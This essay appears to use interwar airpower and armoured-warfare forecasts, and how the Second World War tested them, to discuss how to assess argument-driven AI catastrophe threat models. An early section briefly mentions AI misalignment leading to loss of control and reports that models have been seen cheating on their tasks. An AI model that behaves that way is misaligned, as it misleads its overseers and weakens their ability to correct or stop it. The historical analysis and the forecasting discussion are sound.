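# What interwar military theory's hits and misses teach about argument-driven AI threat models

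## Forecasting weapons that had barely been used

Between 1918 and 1939, military writers in Europe, the Soviet Union and the United States argued over what new weapons would do in the next major war. Bombers, tanks and aircraft carriers had been used for a few years at most, and submarines and poison gas for not much longer. Governments needed forecasts to decide what to buy and how to organize their forces. The writers offered several, which the Second World War then tested.

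Interwar military writers, drawing on the First World War, correctly predicted that massed tanks would break through defended fronts, but wrongly predicted that civilians under bombing would force their governments to surrender within days or weeks. Some writers made both predictions. Their record bears on present-day arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, because those arguments also describe a harm that nobody has yet seen, from a technology that people have only begun to use.

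### What the war had shown by November 1918

Murray (2002), in *Two Lectures*, traced almost every major military change of the Second World War back to the last months of the First. Early forms of combined arms (tanks, infantry, artillery, engineers and aircraft fighting as one force), submarine warfare, carrier warfare and strategic bombing (air attack on an enemy's cities, industry or population, away from the battlefield) had all appeared by then. Albright (1972), in *Forecasts of Future War*, a US Air Force officer's study of the interwar predictions, thought the war had given advocates of the bomber little evidence, because planners had proposed massed raids on civilian targets but nobody had carried them out. The two judgments are compatible, because crews had shown that they could fly to a city and bomb it, but nobody knew what would happen if hundreds of aircraft did so day after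 day.

Aircraft first proved their worth in reconnaissance. According to 1914-1918-online's *Air Warfare*, they brought commanders useful intelligence at Mons, the Marne and Tannenberg in 1914, while French and German airmen made a few strategic raids. Bombers came later and remained weak. The French Farman F.50 of 1918, one of the most advanced Allied bombers, had a range of 260 miles and carried 704 pounds of bombs, according to the historian Bret Devereaux in ACOUP's online essay series *Collections*. Britain formed the Royal Air Force (RAF) in 1918 to strike at Germany, but its bomber force had reached only a fraction of the planned size when the war ended. German raids had killed and frightened Londoners but never approached the weight of attack that the theorists would soon describe.

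Tanks had a short record too, though a more informative one. The first models, which went into action in 1916, were slow and handled rough ground badly, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, but barbed wire, rifle fire and shrapnel did not stop them. Kennedy (2016), in *Tanks and Tank Warfare*, concluded that they made small tactical gains but played no decisive part in the Allied victory, because the machines were limited and doctrine was lacking. Tanks had broken into a front but had not then driven on for days into the enemy's rear. The British staff officer J.F.C. Fuller had planned a similar advance, and Albright relates that Marshal Foch, the Allied supreme commander, approved the plan after repeated delays at lower levels, but the armistice came before it could be carried out.

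An armored breakthrough, in which massed tanks pierce a defended front and drive deep behind it before the defender can close the gap, extended something soldiers had already seen. The forecast that a city would collapse under bombing depended on more assumptions, including better aircraft, a view about defenses that did not yet exist, and a theory of how several million civilians would behave.

### The theorists

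Giulio Douhet, an Italian general, wrote the fullest case for the bomber. A court-martial had imprisoned him during the war for criticizing how it was being fought. Hugh Trenchard commanded British bombers in France in 1918 and led the RAF through the 1920s. Billy Mitchell, an American army airman, campaigned for an air force independent of the army and navy.

Fuller had been chief staff officer of the British Tank Corps and became the tank's most ambitious advocate. Basil Liddell Hart, a British infantry officer turned journalist, argued for mobile warfare to a wide public. Mikhail Tukhachevsky, a Soviet marshal, promoted attacks through the whole depth of an enemy's defenses until Stalin had him shot in 1937. Heinz Guderian helped create Germany's armored divisions and led a corps of them over the Meuse in May 1940. Theatrum Belli's *Les fondations de la science de la guerre* describes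 that crossing as an updated version of Fuller's unused plan.

The tone of these forecasts did not distinguish the good ones from the bad. Fuller (1920) dedicated *Tanks in the Great War* partly to the designers of a machine "destined to revolutionise the science of war." Douhet (1921) described himself in *The Command of the Air* as "convinced with mathematical certainty that the facts would prove me right."

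### Threat models that rest on argument

An argument-driven threat model describes how a technology could cause great harm, and it relies mainly on reasoning because nobody has yet observed that harm. An insurer's estimate of flood damage, by contrast, relies on decades of recorded floods. The difference is a matter of degree, and a model can come to rely less on argument as evidence comes in.

Douhet's forecast rested almost entirely on argument. He wrote that the World War could serve only as a "point of departure," and one already far behind. He likened his method to the calculations that had revealed an unknown planet before any astronomer saw it, and to the mathematics that predicted electromagnetic waves before Heinrich Hertz produced them. But his evidence was much weaker than the astronomers'. They had long series of measured positions and a well-tested law of gravitation, while he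 had some wartime raids and no law connecting tons of bombs to the fall of a government. Where his argument needed such a law, he appealed to the reader's imagination, writing that "we have no difficulty in imagining what would happen" to central London, Paris or Rome under bombardment.

Arguments about AI catastrophe are also forecasts from limited experience. Some describe how misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, could lead to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop systems that act against their interests. Others concern misuse, the deliberate use of AI by people to cause harm. No AI system has yet caused a disaster on the scale these arguments describe, so they still rely heavily on reasoning, though less than they did ten years ago. Writers then had to reason about systems that did not exist. Researchers can now test working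 systems and have seen some of the predicted behavior on a small scale, including models that cheat on their tasks. AI forecasters today are therefore in roughly the same position as Fuller and Douhet after the armistice, with evidence for some parts of their forecasts and none for others.

### Five steps, scored one at a time

Devereaux breaks Douhet's theory into four assumptions: defenders could not intercept the bombers, crews could deliver their bombs accurately, the bombers could carry enough bombs, and bombing would make morale collapse and bring peace. The theory needed all four to be true, and Devereaux judges that none was. Dividing the theory into five steps separates what people do from what their government does, and these steps also fit other weapons.

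| Step | Bombing a city | Armored breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon performs | Aircraft fly far enough with a heavy enough load | Tanks drive far enough without breaking down |
| It reaches its target | Bombers get past the defenses and find the city | Tanks get through the defended front |
| It does the physical damage expected | Bombs wreck the area and cause the predicted casualties | Tanks overrun guns, headquarters and supply lines |
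| People and institutions respond as expected | Workers flee or riot and public services fail | Commanders lose control of the battle and units give up |
| The political result follows | The government accepts the enemy's terms | The government accepts the enemy's terms |

A passage Fuller published in 1923, reprinted in Airminded's *The madness ends here* (2008), covers all five. Fuller imagined 500 aircraft over London, each carrying 500 ten-pound bombs of, say, mustard gas. That is 5,000 pounds per aircraft, seven times the Farman's load, but it was not far-fetched, since Douhet had reported two years earlier that aircraft with two-ton loads already existed. In his scenario, the aircraft reach the city and cause 200,000 minor casualties, while the winning side's losses "may be actually nil." Within half an hour the city is in a panic, and soon crowds storm the hospitals and traffic stops.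 Terror brings down the government, the enemy dictates terms, and the war is over in 48 hours.

Fuller used his firmest language for the weakest steps in his argument. He wrote that the bombs "might" cause the casualties, which a chemist or a gunner could have checked. But London "will be" a Bedlam and the government "will be" swept away, and nobody in 1923 had evidence for either claim.

The steps also multiply. Suppose a forecaster gives each one an 80 percent chance, provided that the earlier ones hold. The chance of the whole chain is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. To be as sure of the outcome as Douhet was, a forecaster has to be nearly certain at every link. (The sum covers one route only. A country might still surrender for reasons that the forecaster never mentioned.)

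Scoring each step separately takes care because the steps affect one another. Albright noticed that Douhet's prediction of mass despair assumed an unopposed attacker, and that people who could see effective defenses at work might well react differently. A claim about how civilians respond therefore has to be tested against cases that resemble the ones its author described. If no such case occurred, the claim counts as untested rather than failed.

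### Why the theorist is the wrong thing to score

In *Some Notes on the Evolution of Air Doctrine*, the American strategist Brodie (1954) admired the rigor of Douhet's argument but faulted its premises. He found that the Second World War had proved Douhet wrong "on almost every important point he made." He also saw that this verdict depends on how general a claim one tests. Douhet was right that bombing cities would be a large part of the next war, but wrong that a modest weight of bombs would quickly decide it.

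Brodie then pointed out that the atomic bomb had made up for Douhet's error about bomb weight in a way nobody could have foreseen. If we are scoring Douhet himself, his score has to change in August 1945. But his claim was about the explosives, incendiaries and gases of the 1920s, so Hiroshima doesn't support it.

Douhet also got some things right. By his own account, he argued in 1909 that airplanes would displace airships and that thousands of military aircraft would one day fly under an independent air ministry. He also thought an airplane would probably beat a battleship. Some of these predictions deserve less credit because he spent years campaigning for the air ministry, but it would be odd to dismiss them because he misjudged civilians.

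Fuller's record is just as mixed. He was right about armored forces and very probably wrong about what gas would do to London. He also misjudged how many men a mechanized war would need. A 1920 newspaper review, *The Next War*, quoted him as having given up his old belief in conscription for "a mechanical army which requires a few men" and powerful machines. Conscript armies of millions fought the Second World War, in which the tank proved its value. Liddell Hart backed the tank and the aircraft but put still more hope in gas, which Albright says he rated above every other armament for mobility, surprise and striking power.

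Albright's study divides the reformers into enthusiasts for a single weapon, such as Douhet and Mitchell, and broader thinkers, such as Fuller and Liddell Hart. It reports that Fuller and Liddell Hart both saw aircraft mainly as support for surface forces. That may be fair to the Fuller of 1920 and 1921, but two years later he was describing a war won from the air in 48 hours. Sorting people this way weakens the study a little, because such a passage is easy to miss once Fuller is classed as a broader thinker.

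Quotation also distorts the record. Writers have often credited Fuller's London passage to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who quoted it in 1936. Airminded criticizes historians for letting the passage stand for many other sources, whose views varied. The most lurid forecasts get repeated, so a tally of famous predictions will make the interwar writers look worse than they were.

### Forecasts with an "if" in them

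A forecast can be conditional, predicting what will follow if something else happens first, or unconditional, predicting that an event will happen. Douhet's argument about Treviso, a town in northern Italy, is conditional. Austro-Hungarian airmen bombed the town 32 times between April 1916 and October 1918, dropping about 75 tons in all by his estimate, and it survived. Douhet argued that the same weight of bombs, in the right mixture of explosive, incendiary and gas, would have destroyed Treviso completely if dropped in one day. Whether or not he was right, his argument does not show that an enemy will ever attempt such an attack.

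Douhet's prediction about the next war also depended on a claim about what governments would choose to do: "future wars will be total in character and scope." Albright thought this was a serious weakness in the airpower writers generally. They assumed that the available weapons would determine how a war was fought, so hardly any of them considered that a government might hold a weapon back for fear of retaliation.

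Mitchell forecast in 1919 that within ten years technical progress would allow a nation that won control of the air to dictate peace to the United States. Part of the forecast was conditional on winning that control, but the ten-year deadline was not, and by 1929 no country had aircraft that could force peace terms on the United States. Douhet wrote only that Japan and the United States might be able to attack each other in the "not too distant future," which is very hard to get wrong because it sets no date.

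The distinction also determines what counts as a test. Brodie called the Second World War a fair test of Douhet's theory because the bomber fleets and bomb tonnages far exceeded what Douhet had thought sufficient. He was right about tonnage, but the raids Douhet imagined included gas and Fuller's relied on it, and no air force dropped gas on the cities of Britain, Germany or Japan. Fuller's claim about London is therefore strictly untested, although the way Londoners behaved under explosives and fire weighs heavily against it. Douhet's theory is more open to refutation because he also claimed that a factory's workforce would break up after seeing a single machine shop destroyed, even with very few deaths. That claim didn't depend on gas, and the war tested it many times.

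Forecasts tend to lose their conditions as they spread. Pixley (2005) points out in *False Gospel for Airpower Strategy* that Douhet set limits on where his theory applied, and that his favorite example of a country outside those limits was the United States. Yet Brodie records that leading American air officers eagerly read a condensed translation of *The Command of the Air* in the mid-1930s, and that their doctrine came to match Douhet's even in some finer details.

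## The case for a knock-out blow from the air

In Britain between the wars, many people expected the next war to open with a knock-out blow, a massed air attack on London and other cities that would force the government to surrender within days or weeks. Airminded's *Facing Armageddon*, a historian's talk on the fear of bombing, finds the idea in novels, films and the work of military experts, and notes that the fictional and factual versions were often very similar. Officials preparing for the attack based their casualty estimates on thin wartime records, but they had almost no evidence that civilians would panic.

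### Douhet's calculation

Douhet assumed that 100 kilograms of explosive, incendiary or gas would destroy everything within 25 meters. A circle ten times as wide has 100 times the area, so destroying everything within 250 meters would take 10 tons. The bomb casings would weigh as much again, so a squadron would need ten aircraft carrying two tons each. A fleet of 1,000 bombers would provide 100 such squadrons. If half of them flew each day, the fleet could destroy 50 city centers daily.

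This part of the argument covers the weapon's performance and the physical damage. The geometry is right, but it requires the bombs to land perfectly spaced. If the same 100 charges fell at random inside the circle, some of the areas they destroyed would overlap, and about 37 percent of the ground would be outside all of them. Douhet knew that crews would need training to spread their bombs evenly, and he was willing to determine the exact number of aircraft from experience. He said only that the 25-meter radius, on which everything else depended, was "consistent with present practice."

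He also used arithmetic to argue that the bombers would reach their targets. If an attacker can choose among 20 targets, a defender who does not know which is next must guard each with a force as strong as the attacker's, and so needs 20 times as many aircraft. Italian fighters had seldom taken off in time to stop a raid, and Douhet compared antiaircraft gunners to a man chasing a homing pigeon on a bicycle. He concluded that the only real defense was to destroy the enemy's aircraft on the ground. That follows if the defender does not know where the bombers are heading, which was usually true in 1921, but a defender with enough warning can send the same fighters to whichever target is threatened.

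Douhet's account of how people would respond to bombing consisted mostly of rhetorical questions. He asked what authority could keep order once news of the first raids had spread, and whether the sight of one enemy plane would be enough to stampede the population. His evidence was an incident at Brescia, where a funeral for air raid victims broke up in panic because a mourner mistook a bird for an aircraft. That is some evidence that people who have just been bombed are easily frightened, but not that they will stop working or obeying. Without further argument, he concluded that the people would "rise up and demand an end to the war" before their army and navy had time to mobilize.

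Douhet argued that the raids of 1915 to 1918 had produced no such uprising because the damage came too slowly and nations recovered between blows. In his view, half the destruction of the World War would have been enough if it had come within three months, and a quarter if it had come within eight days. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it meant that no existing case could count for or against his claim about civilians.

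### Trenchard, Mitchell and Baldwin

When the government published Trenchard's dispatch on the British bombing of Germany, The Spectator (1919) reported his view that the moral effect of bombs was twenty times as great as their material effect, and added that most Londoners would agree. "Moral effect" meant the effect on morale, which covers both what civilians think of the war and whether they go on working and obeying. Trenchard did not separate the two, and neither shares a unit with wrecked buildings, so his ratio was a conviction rather than a measurement. His force was small, and the large bombers intended for Berlin were ready only three days before the armistice. He had chosen to attack as many industrial towns as his aircraft could reach, so that none would feel safe. Intelligence teams from the RAF and the US Air Service later found that the bombing had achieved less than the official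 account claimed. The ratio suited the commander of such a force because it attributed nearly all of the bombing's effect to morale, which a survey of the damage could not measure.

In the United States, according to *Airpower in 20th Century*, Mitchell, like Douhet and Trenchard, expected that destroying "vital centers" would break an enemy's will faster than armies could.

Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, made the most famous statement of the case on November 10, 1932, when he told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through." He said the only defense was to kill more women and children more quickly than the enemy did. His main claim was that bombers would reach their targets, though he also said that the next war would wipe out European civilization.

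Airminded explains why the claim seemed plausible. London is about 50 miles from the coast, and observers could usually detect incoming aircraft only as they crossed it. A First World War bomber covered that distance in around half an hour, and a Second World War bomber in about ten minutes. Fighters needed most of the warning time to climb to the bombers' height. In the 1930s this left them five to ten minutes to spare, which a late report or a bank of cloud could use up. Keeping fighters in the air all day would have taken far more of them than Britain had. At the start of the decade the RAF's fastest aircraft was a bomber, the Hawker Hart, and air defense exercises seemed to confirm how hard interception was.

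Baldwin's claim therefore depended on how far away the defenders could detect a raid, but he said "always" without stating that condition. Radar changed that distance within seven years. He also didn't say how many bombers would get through. It was close to certain that some would reach London, but a knock-out blow required a large share of them to get there day after day, and the RAF's own planners had doubts about that.

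### Where fifty casualties a ton came from

Planners also needed to know how many people a ton of bombs would kill and injure. *The Expected Attack*, Titmuss's chapter in the official history of Britain's wartime social services, reconstructs how they estimated this. Germany dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain during the First World War and caused 4,820 casualties, 1,413 of them deaths, or 16 casualties a ton. London was more crowded and suffered more casualties a ton, 121 in two daylight raids and 52 in sixteen night raids. In 1924 the Air Staff, who did the RAF's planning, settled on 50 casualties a ton for densely populated areas and assumed that a third of the casualties would die.

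They could have chosen a higher figure than fifty. A forecast prepared in the same year for the government's air raid committee predicted that three-quarters of the bombs would be dropped in daylight raids. If we weight the two London rates accordingly, we get about 104 casualties a ton, roughly twice the adopted figure. But planners had a case for discounting the daylight raids. The worst of them, on June 13, 1917, killed 162 people and injured 432, and *Air-raid casualties in the First World War* (Jones, 2015) describes public anger about the lack of warning after another raid in July. Planners could expect that people in a future war would at least have time to get indoors.

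The night figure was also weak, as Titmuss explains in *The Expected Consequences*, the next chapter of the history. The Air Staff divided 1,088 casualties by 21 tons of bombs, but the official history of the air war put the weight at about 24.5 tons. The casualties also included 130 people hit by British antiaircraft shells and 28 hurt in a rush for a shelter. Such accidents could happen again, but they would not increase in proportion to the weight of bombs. Excluding them and using the higher tonnage lowers the rate to 38 casualties per ton. Another 123 casualties, more than a tenth of the total, came from one disaster at a printing works in Long Acre where people were sheltering. With so few raids in the data, a single bomb could noticeably change the multiplier.

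The planners' larger mistake was to assume that casualties per ton would stay constant. Titmuss pointed out that when a city is heavily bombed, many people leave and the injured go to hospitals elsewhere, so each further ton falls on fewer people. Treviso shows how large this effect can be. Douhet recorded 30 dead and 50 wounded there in the first raids, after which the inhabitants left. If nobody was hurt later, the 75 tons of bombs dropped on the town caused about one casualty per ton.

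### How the expected tonnage grew

These faults would have mattered little if planners had expected raids like those of 1918, when the heaviest attack on London delivered three tons. They expected far more. In 1922 Lord Balfour, who chaired the Committee of Imperial Defence, the body that advised the cabinet on defense, warned that an enemy on the Continent could drop 75 tons a day on London indefinitely. The table lists the later estimates given by Titmuss, with the daily casualties that each implies at 50 a ton. (Balfour's estimate came two years before the multiplier.)

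| Year of estimate | Tons of bombs expected per day | Casualties per day at 50 a ton |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 75 | 3,750 |
| 1924 | 100 on the first day, 75 on the second, then 50 | 5,000, then 3,750, then 2,500 |
| 1934 | Up to 150 | Up to 7,500 |
| 1937 | 644, with a possible 3,500 on the first day | 32,200, with a possible 175,000 on the first day |
| 1939 | 700 | 35,000 |

Most of the growth came after 1934, and for good reason, since Germany was building an air force much faster than the Air Staff had thought possible. To reach the 1937 figure, the Air Staff started with the 1,710 bombers it expected Germany to have by April 1939, which could drop a total of 2,250 tons a day. It took off a third for bombers that would attack France, which left 1,500 tons. It then made deductions for British counterattacks, fighters, guns, bad weather, forced landings and other losses, and arrived at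 644 tons.

Five years after Baldwin's speech, the Air Staff expected only 43 percent of the bombs that Germany could send against Britain to arrive. They were far less careful about the first day. To allow for a supposed German love of the "Kolossal", they raised their estimate for that day to 3,500 tons, 50 percent more than they thought the whole bomber force could drop in a day. Presumably they imagined crews flying extra sorties.

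In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence extended these estimates to a sixty-day bombing campaign. To work out what compensation the state might owe, it assumed that 600,000 people would be killed and 1,200,000 injured. At 50 casualties a ton, 1.8 million casualties correspond to 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day, close to the Air Staff's estimate of 644. The Air Staff had also assumed that one third of casualties would be killed and two thirds injured. Every part of the forecast therefore goes back to one estimate of German strength and eighteen raids on London.

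Another committee estimated property damage in the same way. Bombs had caused £14,250 of damage per ton over the First World War, but £35,000 per ton in the year to May 1918. The committee used the higher figure and concluded that bombing in the first three weeks of a war might cause £550 million of damage, about five percent of the value of all buildings in Britain and their contents.

Estimates outside government were similar. In 1939 Liddell Hart suggested 250,000 dead and injured in the first week, close to the 245,000 that result from seven days of bombing at 700 tons a day and 50 casualties a ton. A pamphlet from the Air Raid Defence League, a campaigning group, estimated at least 200,000 casualties from 3,000 tons dropped on crowded districts over ten days, or about 67 a ton. This agreement was weak confirmation at best, because anyone estimating casualties had to start from the same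 few raids.

By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure of 50 had come from. The Ministry of Health was in no position to dispute the Air Staff's figures and could only work out their implications. Titmuss acknowledged that the people who made the estimates knew how speculative they were and had a duty to imagine the worst. But the caveats were lost as the numbers were passed on, and everyone based their plans on a figure meant as a grim possibility.

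New evidence from Spain raised the multiplier in 1938. The Air Raid Precautions Department learned that 42 tons of bombs had reportedly caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona that March, including 1,000 deaths. It rounded this to 72 casualties a ton and divided the injured equally into serious and slight cases, although nothing in the reports supported this. About six months later, in mid-1939, the Home Office received figures for almost the whole war. Some 730 tons had fallen on Barcelona, causing 17.2 casualties a ton. Titmuss could not establish from the files whether all the officials concerned saw this lower figure, or what they made of it.

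The Barcelona average is very close to Britain's 16 casualties a ton in the First World War. In both cases, planners took the rate from a short, bad stretch of bombing and applied it to a long campaign. They had a fair reason to set aside the British average, because it included bombs that fell outside London. That reason did not apply to the Barcelona average, which came from a single crowded city.

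### Why officials expected panic

The belief that civilians would break arose separately from the multiplier, and began with the crowds in London's Underground. On many nights in the winter of 1917–18 more than 100,000 people sheltered there, and on one night in February as many as 300,000, although the raiders were perhaps half a dozen slow aircraft. In 1924 the government's first air raid committee reviewed reports of these crowds, along with evidence from railways and some industries on how raids had affected their workers. It concluded that the effect on morale in a future war would be "out of all proportion greater" than the physical effect. The committee thought chaos would most probably start with a collapse among the people who ran vital public services.

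The evidence about workers was relevant to that claim, but the Tube crowds were much less so. By the autumn of 1917, according to Jones, the authorities had opened 86 stations as shelters with room for a quarter of a million people, and special constables enforced rules there. Londoners who sheltered there overnight were following government arrangements. Jones also found signs that people adjusted to the raids. A woman in west London wrote to her brother at the front in October 1917 that she had "got past the stage of being nervous." The raids frightened and angered people, but no sustained public campaign to stop the war followed.

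The fear persisted in the 1930s. In 1931 the first evacuation committee saw its task as preventing "a disorderly general flight," and considered putting a police cordon around London. Winston Churchill told the House of Commons in 1934 that bombing would drive at least three or four million people out of the capital. By 1938 the police were asking for 17,000 regular troops to control the exodus and prevent panic at stations. Class feeling may have contributed. Airminded links the depictions of rioting Londoners to an old upper- and middle-class fear of the mob, which the Russian Revolution had revived.

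Doctors gave the expectation a scientific appearance. In 1938 a committee of eminent London psychiatrists told the Ministry of Health that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Titmuss calculated that, on the government's figures, this meant three to four million cases of acute panic, hysteria and other neuroses in the first six months. The same ratio applied to the 1.8 million casualties in the compensation estimate gives 5.4 million. The psychiatrists' forecast carried over every error in the casualty multiplier and added a second multiplier with less evidence behind it. People who wrote to the ministry in support of the forecast sometimes cited Spain. But in May 1939 Professor Mira, who held the chair of psychiatry in Barcelona, told the ministry that there had been no marked increase in acute mental illness during the civil war and that hysteria was very rare.

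Titmuss went through many thousands of government papers and found hardly a hint that the fear about morale rested "on much else than instinctive opinion." Hindsight may have made his judgment harsher, since he wrote after the Blitz, Germany's bombing of British cities in 1940–41. But the papers contain nothing on morale comparable to the Air Staff's table of raids, casualties and tons of bombs, which at least gave later readers figures to check.

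The final step, from panic to surrender, received even less attention. Marshal Foch spoke of bombing that would crush a nation's morale and so disarm its government. British planners mostly prepared for disorder and fleeing civilians without explaining how these would lead a cabinet to accept the enemy's terms. Sir Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, feared a general panic, but Jones reports that he also said victory would go to the country whose people endured bombardment longer. Such a contest could last for years.

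### Contemporaries who doubted it

Some specialists rejected the claim that bombers could not be stopped. They included Hugh Dowding, who would lead the RAF's fighters in 1940, and Claire Chennault, who argued for fighters at the US Army's air school against colleagues committed to the bomber. In 1935 the physicist Frederick Lindemann complained in a letter to the *Daily Telegraph* that people in authority had a "fatal obsession" with the idea that no defense was possible.

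The biologist J.B.S. Haldane disputed a different part of the argument, the claim that heavy losses had to cause panic. He had served on a cabinet committee on air defense in the 1920s and had been through several air raids in Spain. In *A.R.P.*, Haldane (1938) accepted most of the physical forecast. He took a rate of 20 deaths a ton from the raids on England and Barcelona, slightly more than the Air Staff's multiplier implied, and thought a knock-out blow might kill 50,000 to 100,000 Londoners. But he pointed out that influenza had killed perhaps 50,000 people in London in 1918–19, and nobody had fled to remote villages. The comparison is imperfect, as he recognized, because people fear human enemies more than germs.

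Haldane's observations in Madrid were better evidence. He had arrived expecting something like the London of 1917. Between late October 1936 and early January 1937, 35 raids killed about 1,000 people in the city, yet he saw the trams keep running and had trouble persuading people to take shelter. He called it "mass heroism." He also reported less calm reactions. After a raid on one village, the inhabitants ran into the fields when more aircraft appeared, and he ran with them.

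The bombing of Barcelona in March 1938 was the closest thing to a trial of the knock-out blow before the Second World War. Bombers attacked the city 13 times in under two days, and by Haldane's account about a quarter of the population fled to the country in what he called a panic. But the government "kept its head," and he saw no threat of a revolution to end the war. On Haldane's evidence, people partly reacted as Douhet had predicted, but the political result did not follow. Douhet could have replied that a real blow would be many times heavier than the 41 tons of bombs Haldane counted.

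Haldane was campaigning for deep shelters, so it suited him to argue that the danger was great and that panic could be avoided. He thought Londoners would stay calm only if they were sure that nobody was profiting from the war and that the rich shared the danger. He considered both unlikely in Britain, so he did not expect Londoners to behave like the people of Madrid.

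## Whether bombers reached and hit their targets

For a knock-out blow to work, bombers had to get past the defenses, and their crews had to find the target and hit it, day after day. Thousands of raids in the Second World War tested both requirements. In daylight, bombers without fighter escorts suffered losses that no air force could sustain. At night most bombers got through, but in the early years many crews could not find their target city. By 1944 the Allies had made much progress on both problems, and nearly five years into the war their bombing crippled Germany's fuel supply.

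### Why Baldwin's claim was reasonable in 1932

Baldwin's statement that the bomber would always get through was a fair summary of the evidence when he made it. According to *Disarmament and Rearmament*, a chapter of Britain's official war history, bombers flew twice as fast as in 1918, and nobody could reliably detect them far enough out to sea for fighters to intercept them. Engineers tried huge concrete "acoustic mirrors" to collect engine noise, with disappointing results. They also considered detecting engine heat or the electrical effects of the ignition, but those methods had serious defects too. The alternative was to keep fighters in the air, which took six squadrons for every one on patrol.

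The bombers' speed advantage was unlikely to last. Bombers had been the first to get new engines and streamlined construction, but designers could use both in fighters too. A British racing seaplane passed 400 miles an hour in 1931, a year before Baldwin spoke, and its designer, R.J. Mitchell, later designed the Spitfire. In 1934 the Air Ministry specified much faster fighters. The Spitfire and the Hurricane, each with eight machine guns, entered service about four years later.

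### How the British defense worked

In January 1935 H.E. Wimperis, the Air Ministry's director of scientific research, asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt whether radio waves could disable an aircraft or its crew. Watson-Watt replied that they could not, but that they might locate the aircraft, and this suggestion led to radar. He was already measuring the height of the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, by sending up a radio pulse and timing its echo. Radio waves travel 186,000 miles a second, so the echo from an aircraft 40 miles away returns in about four ten-thousandths of a second.

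Dowding, who then ran the ministry's research, asked for evidence that an aircraft would return a detectable echo. On February 26 a Heyford bomber flew back and forth through the beam of the Daventry radio station. A receiver six miles from the station picked up the bomber's echoes on three of four runs, at ranges of up to eight miles. By July an experimental station on the Suffolk coast could follow an aircraft for 25 miles. Building a full chain took much longer, and in the summer of 1937 only one of the twenty planned stations worked properly.

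By the summer of 1940 a daylight interception went through five stages:

1. Coastal radar stations detected aircraft over the sea and estimated their distance, direction, height and number. Planners had counted on a range of 40 miles for aircraft above 3,000 feet, and the stations often did better.
2. The stations telephoned their readings to Fighter Command's headquarters at Stanmore, where staff compared overlapping reports and settled on a single track for each raid.
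3. Once the raiders crossed the coast, the volunteers of the Observer Corps followed them by eye and ear and telephoned in their positions.
4. Staff in the operations rooms plotted the raids on map tables, and commanders decided which squadrons to send up.
5. A controller on the ground directed the pilots by radio until they could see the enemy.

A bomber could fly the 50 miles from the coast to London in ten minutes. Radar that detected it 40 miles out to sea added eight minutes, nearly doubling the warning. Radar also invalidated Douhet's argument that a defender must guard every target at full strength.

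In a despatch published after the war, Dowding conceded that radar's counts of incoming aircraft were sometimes wrong by three or four hundred percent (The London Gazette, 1946). The counts mattered because he estimated that the Germans had sent about four fighters for each bomber. The coastal stations also missed low-flying aircraft. Even so, the system brought British fighters to German bombers often enough that the Germans gave up their main daylight offensive and turned to bombing by night.

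According to a later Fighter Command despatch in The London Gazette, radar and observers could locate a bomber accurately enough for a pilot to find it by day but not at night. Night fighters needed their own radar and special ground stations to direct them. The scientists had put long-range warning first because they expected massed attacks at the start of a war. The night equipment came too late for most of the Blitz, so Baldwin's claim that the bomber would always get through was close to the truth that winter.

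### The American theory of a few vital targets

American airmen had a more precise version of the bomber theory. Instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School, where the US Army educated its air officers, taught that the industries of a modern economy depend on one another. If bombers destroyed a few of them, such as electric power, railways, steel or oil, the rest would stop working and the enemy could no longer supply its armies. They used the US economy as their model.

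Power stations are hard to find at night, so bombers had to attack in daylight. To survive, they would fly high and in close formation, covering each other with machine guns. The Norden bombsight and the four-engined B-17 bomber seemed to make this possible. *Air Force Strategic Bombing and Its Counterpoints* (Trimble, 2018) quotes the instructor Kenneth Walker as teaching that a well-planned and well-flown attack "cannot be stopped." But the evidence for accuracy came from easy conditions, with nobody shooting at the bombers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the best bombardiers did well in good weather against targets that were typically huge circles painted on the ground.

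The British tried unescorted daylight formations in the first months of the war. On September 4, 1939, they sent 29 bombers against German warships. Ten found no target and seven did not return. Three or four bombs hit the battleship *Scheer* but failed to explode. That December, Trimble records, the defenders of Wilhelmshaven shot down 12 of 22 bombers. The RAF soon switched to bombing mostly at night.

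Ira Eaker, who commanded the US Eighth Air Force in England, expected B-17 formations to lose 5 percent or less of their aircraft on each mission into Germany. At a 5 percent loss rate, a crew has about a 21 percent chance of surviving thirty missions. British crews in early 1943 had a 17 percent chance of completing a thirty-mission tour, which implies an average loss of 5.7 percent per mission.

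The ball-bearing works at Schweinfurt looked like an ideal target because about half of Germany's output came from the area and war production required bearings. According to the official United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), 200 B-17s attacked on August 17, 1943, and 36 were lost, or 18 percent. On October 14 the air force lost 62 of 228, or 27 percent, and another 138 returned damaged. Trimble gives a total of 291 bombers for the October attack, probably because he includes aircraft that turned back. Even with that total, the loss was 21 percent, four times Eaker's limit. A force that lost 27 percent of its bombers on every mission would shrink by more than 60 percent in three missions.

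The Americans stopped flying deep into Germany without escorts and did not bomb Schweinfurt again for four months. In September, bearing output there had fallen to 35 percent of its earlier level, but the Germans used the pause to spread production among other sites. They also drew on stocks and redesigned equipment to take other kinds of bearings. The raids had damaged the buildings far more than the machine tools. The survey's investigators found no evidence that the attacks had measurably affected essential war production. The instructors had been right that bearings were indispensable, but their theory also required that the enemy could not find substitutes or repair the plants before the bombers returned. This second requirement was much harder to test because losses on the way to the target kept the bombers from returning soon enough.

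### What the escorts changed

Long-range fighters made deep daylight raids possible again. The P-51 Mustang arrived in December 1943, and detachable fuel tanks extended the range of the P-47 Thunderbolt. In early 1944 commanders told the escorts to seek out German fighters as well as protect the bombers. American airmen claimed to have destroyed about 3,450 German fighters from January to March. Such claims tend to be too high, but German generals said after the war that they had only 80 operational aircraft to oppose the Normandy landings in June.

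The bombing of aircraft factories contributed to this result unexpectedly, by drawing German fighters into battle. The Germans had to send them up to defend the factories, and they lost experienced pilots whom they could not replace. Trimble cites historians who consider this attrition the main contribution of strategic bombing up to June 1944. The bombing did not stop production, and the German air force accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, up from 15,596 in 1942.

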